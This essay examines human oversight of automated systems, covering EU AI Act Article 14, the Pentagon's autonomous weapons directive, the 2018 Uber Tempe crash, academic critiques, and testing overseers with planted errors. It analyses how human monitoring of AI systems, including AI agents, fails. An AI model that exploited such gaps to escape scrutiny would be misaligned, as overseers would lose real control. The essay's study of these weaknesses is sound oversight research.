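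Suppose a program flags possible fraud in welfare claims, but a clerk must approve before any payment stops. In one office, the clerk sees only a name and a risk score, has 30 seconds for each case, and must justify every disagreement to a manager. In another, the clerk can read the file, phone the claimant and take an hour. Both clerks are in the loop, but the first cannot tell whether the program is right and has good reason not to object.

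Military usage is just as loose. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes an expected move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements could be true, depending on which decisions count as critical.

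The phrases also describe how people use a machine more than they describe the machine itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator in the loop.

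### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Union's AI Act lists what the overseer must be able to do, without using these phrases. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which normally include a program that helps a public authority withdraw welfare payments. The system's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This table matches the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14* to the supervisor's five functions: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn.

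| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Supervisory function |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Monitor |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias | None in particular, since trust affects them all |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Monitor |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Plan, when deciding whether to use it; otherwise Intervene |
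| 4(e) | Intervene, or interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Intervene |

Clause (a), for example, would require the provider to tell the welfare office that the program makes more mistakes about people with irregular earnings. The clerk would also need some way to notice if the program's mistakes suddenly became more common.

Clause (b) is the weakest because people who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. A provider could also argue that an on-screen warning is enough to keep the clerk aware.

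Clause (c) matters more than it may seem to, because a risk score is easy to misread. A score of 90 could mean that 90 percent of such claims are fraudulent, or only that the claim looks more suspicious than 90 percent of the others. Under the second reading, if 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, only a tenth of the claims scoring above 90 would be fraudulent even if the program were perfect. A clerk who assumed the first reading would be wrong about most of these claimants.

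Clause (d) lets the clerk say no, but a formal power may be unusable in practice, as it was on the 737 MAX. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a safe state under clause (e). If the welfare program halts, payments could continue or stop, and stopping them could leave honest claimants without rent money.

Article 14 leaves out instructing and learning, and most of planning. The provider defines the system's purpose, and other parts of the Act require the deployer, the organisation using the system, to report problems back, so the provider can learn from mistakes. But Article 14 does not entitle the clerk to change the program's settings or to be told whether a claimant turned out to be honest. Without that feedback, the clerk may repeat misjudgements for years. The article also does not require clerks to keep up the skill of assessing claims themselves, which they would need if the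 program halted.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a station. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both would confirm only 4 percent. The gain is smaller if both are looking at the same blurred photograph. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those areas.

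The article requires providers to make it possible for people to oversee systems "effectively", but does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

None of these duties applies yet, so their effects cannot be measured. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

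### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The US Defense Department has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates back to November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

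Commanders can exercise this judgement before they launch the weapon. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. These weapons must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. Much of the human contribution is therefore planning and instructing, whereas Article 14 concentrates on what people can do while a system is running.

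The directive requires the interface to be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before the military uses them.

One exemption from this senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons are automated because there is no time to approve each shot. But an operator with only seconds to veto a shot contributes little judgement, as the Patriot crews found, so the decisions made before deployment matter more. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and the ordinary approval process.

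Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for keeping the ambiguous phrase about human judgement when it rewrote the directive. The United States had told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This is a reasonable argument against one fixed rule for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the Department couldn't define the phrase for each kind of weapon.

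In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Department's directives website still carried the January 2023 text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an update should treat the software that chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them.

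Congress may fill in the details first. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, receive adequate data about it, stop it and take manual control. These requirements resemble Article 14, but the bill would usefully add records of how the weapon selected its targets, which investigators could examine afterwards.

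Agencies may not follow their own written policies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, although the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage such monitoring. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

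### How a duty of oversight might reduce harm

The case for requiring oversight can be set out in steps:

1. The rule makes an organisation assign someone to oversee the system.
2. That person can detect the system's errors.
3. The person can act before an error does harm.
4. The person is willing to act.
5. The person therefore prevents harm that the system would otherwise have caused.

The clerk prevents an error only if every step succeeds. Suppose the welfare clerk detects 60 percent of wrongful stoppages, has time to deal with 80 percent of those, and is willing to challenge the program in 90 percent of the cases there is time for. The clerk then prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43 percent, of the wrongful stoppages. If the program alone would make 100 such errors a month, about 57 would still get through.

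Besides the items on the list, the conclusion assumes that the clerk won't introduce too many new errors by rejecting correct decisions, and that the office won't choose a worse program because a clerk will be checking its decisions.

### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the second step usually fails. He concludes that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. The experiments on monitoring and the approval habits of people supervising AI agents are consistent with his conclusion.

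This alone doesn't defeat the argument, because unreliable oversight can still be better than none. The clerk in the example misses more than half of the errors but spares 43 people a month.

Green's other objection is more damaging. He argues that oversight policies give people a false sense of security about adopting algorithms, and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm. In the example, the clerk lets 57 percent of errors through. If the office bought a program that made 300 errors a month instead of 100 because it expected a person to check the results, about 170 errors would get through, compared with 100 from the better program with no clerk. The office would be worse off whenever its confidence in the clerk led it to accept a program that made more than about 1.8 times as many errors.

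Researchers can't easily establish how often this happens, because they would need to know what an agency would have bought without the policy. Green's remedy doesn't depend on how common it is. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it.

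### Elish's objection and the death in Tempe

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even when that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

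On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements and so failed to predict her path.

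The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then took no action for a second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The car warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

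Nobody could have responded to that warning in time. But the Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Vasquez was therefore not blamed for the Tempe crash without having had any chance to prevent it.

The division of blame fits Elish's objection better. The Board also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her inattention was a failure, but it was also a predictable result of Uber having one person watch a mostly reliable car for hours.

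In principle, Article 14 reduces this risk by placing its duties on companies. After an accident, a company could still point out that it had given the overseer a stop button.

### Conditions for effective oversight

One reply to both objections is to specify what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, which apply to the Tempe operator and the hurried welfare clerk like this:

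| Condition | Vasquez | The clerk with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the means to intervene | Yes, the brake and the wheel | Yes, on paper |
| Epistemic access: enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it | Through the windscreen, but not from the car until too late | No, only a name and a score |
| Self-control: being in charge of one's own actions, for example not exhausted | Doubtful after long, monotonous work alone | Depends on the workload |
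| Fitting intentions: the motivation to do the job properly | Doubtful | Weak, since every objection needs defending |

Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, touches on self-control in its clause about automation bias, and does not address motivation. A stop button and a manual would therefore not fully meet the four conditions.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met. That is too strong if "effective" means catching errors, because a capable and motivated person can still miss one. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, so someone has to decide how much knowledge or motivation is enough. They are a good checklist, but they rest on a conceptual argument rather than a trial showing that overseers who meet them catch more errors.

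### Twelve people overseeing an AI examiner

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied the work of oversight with 12 people, in four groups of three, who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. A language model had marked 82 answers to test questions, and each participant had 20 minutes to check its marking, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer.

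Most participants began by regrading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One blamed the layout for looking so much like an ordinary pile of exams that they graded out of habit. On reflection, participants preferred to check a subset, such as answers with full marks or none, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which helps with boredom but is a poor way to find errors.

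The goal also affected how participants felt about the work. One who looked for undeserved marks felt bad about taking them away, while another who looked for students the AI had failed unfairly found the task more satisfying. An overseer who follows that preference will let generous errors through. A university might accept such errors, but a hospital could not accept one that cleared a sick patient to go home.

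Participants then designed paper mock-ups of a better interface. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that nobody would feel obliged to grade them all. This demands less attention, but on the ten-level scale it moves the human's role from approval closer to a veto, since an unread answer keeps the AI's mark. Several groups wanted the AI to show how confident it was, so that they could start with its least certain marks. That would help only if the AI was usually uncertain when it was wrong.

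The workshops show that an instruction to "oversee" a system doesn't tell people what to do, and that motivation depends partly on how the job is designed. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many grading errors people caught, and nobody tested the mock-ups on real work. Twelve people used a system for 20 minutes, which isn't enough to show how overseers would behave after a year.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

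The most direct reply to Green is to plant errors and measure how often human overseers detect them, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for AI agents. Airports already do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

Planting errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. Planting errors regularly makes errors less rare, which should help people catch the real ones too. For the same reason, a single test full of planted errors would overstate how well people do on an ordinary day.

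This is the best evidence for any of the replies, but it comes from picture-searching tasks. A clerk judging a welfare claim has to weigh facts, and may find a planted error much easier or much harder to recognise than a real one. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands showed that planting can expose poor oversight of AI agents, but it did not show that repeated planting improves that oversight.

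Measuring a clerk's detection rate reliably also takes many cases. If a clerk catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the range to about 74 to 85 percent. With one planted error in every 100 cases and 30 seconds per case, one clerk would need about a month of full-time work to review 200 planted errors, so an office would get a result sooner by pooling several clerks' scores. It would also have to count the correct decisions that clerks reject, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

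Article 14 does not require such a test or set a minimum score. Under Green's proposal, an agency would need this kind of evidence before it could cite its clerks' oversight as a reason to adopt the program.
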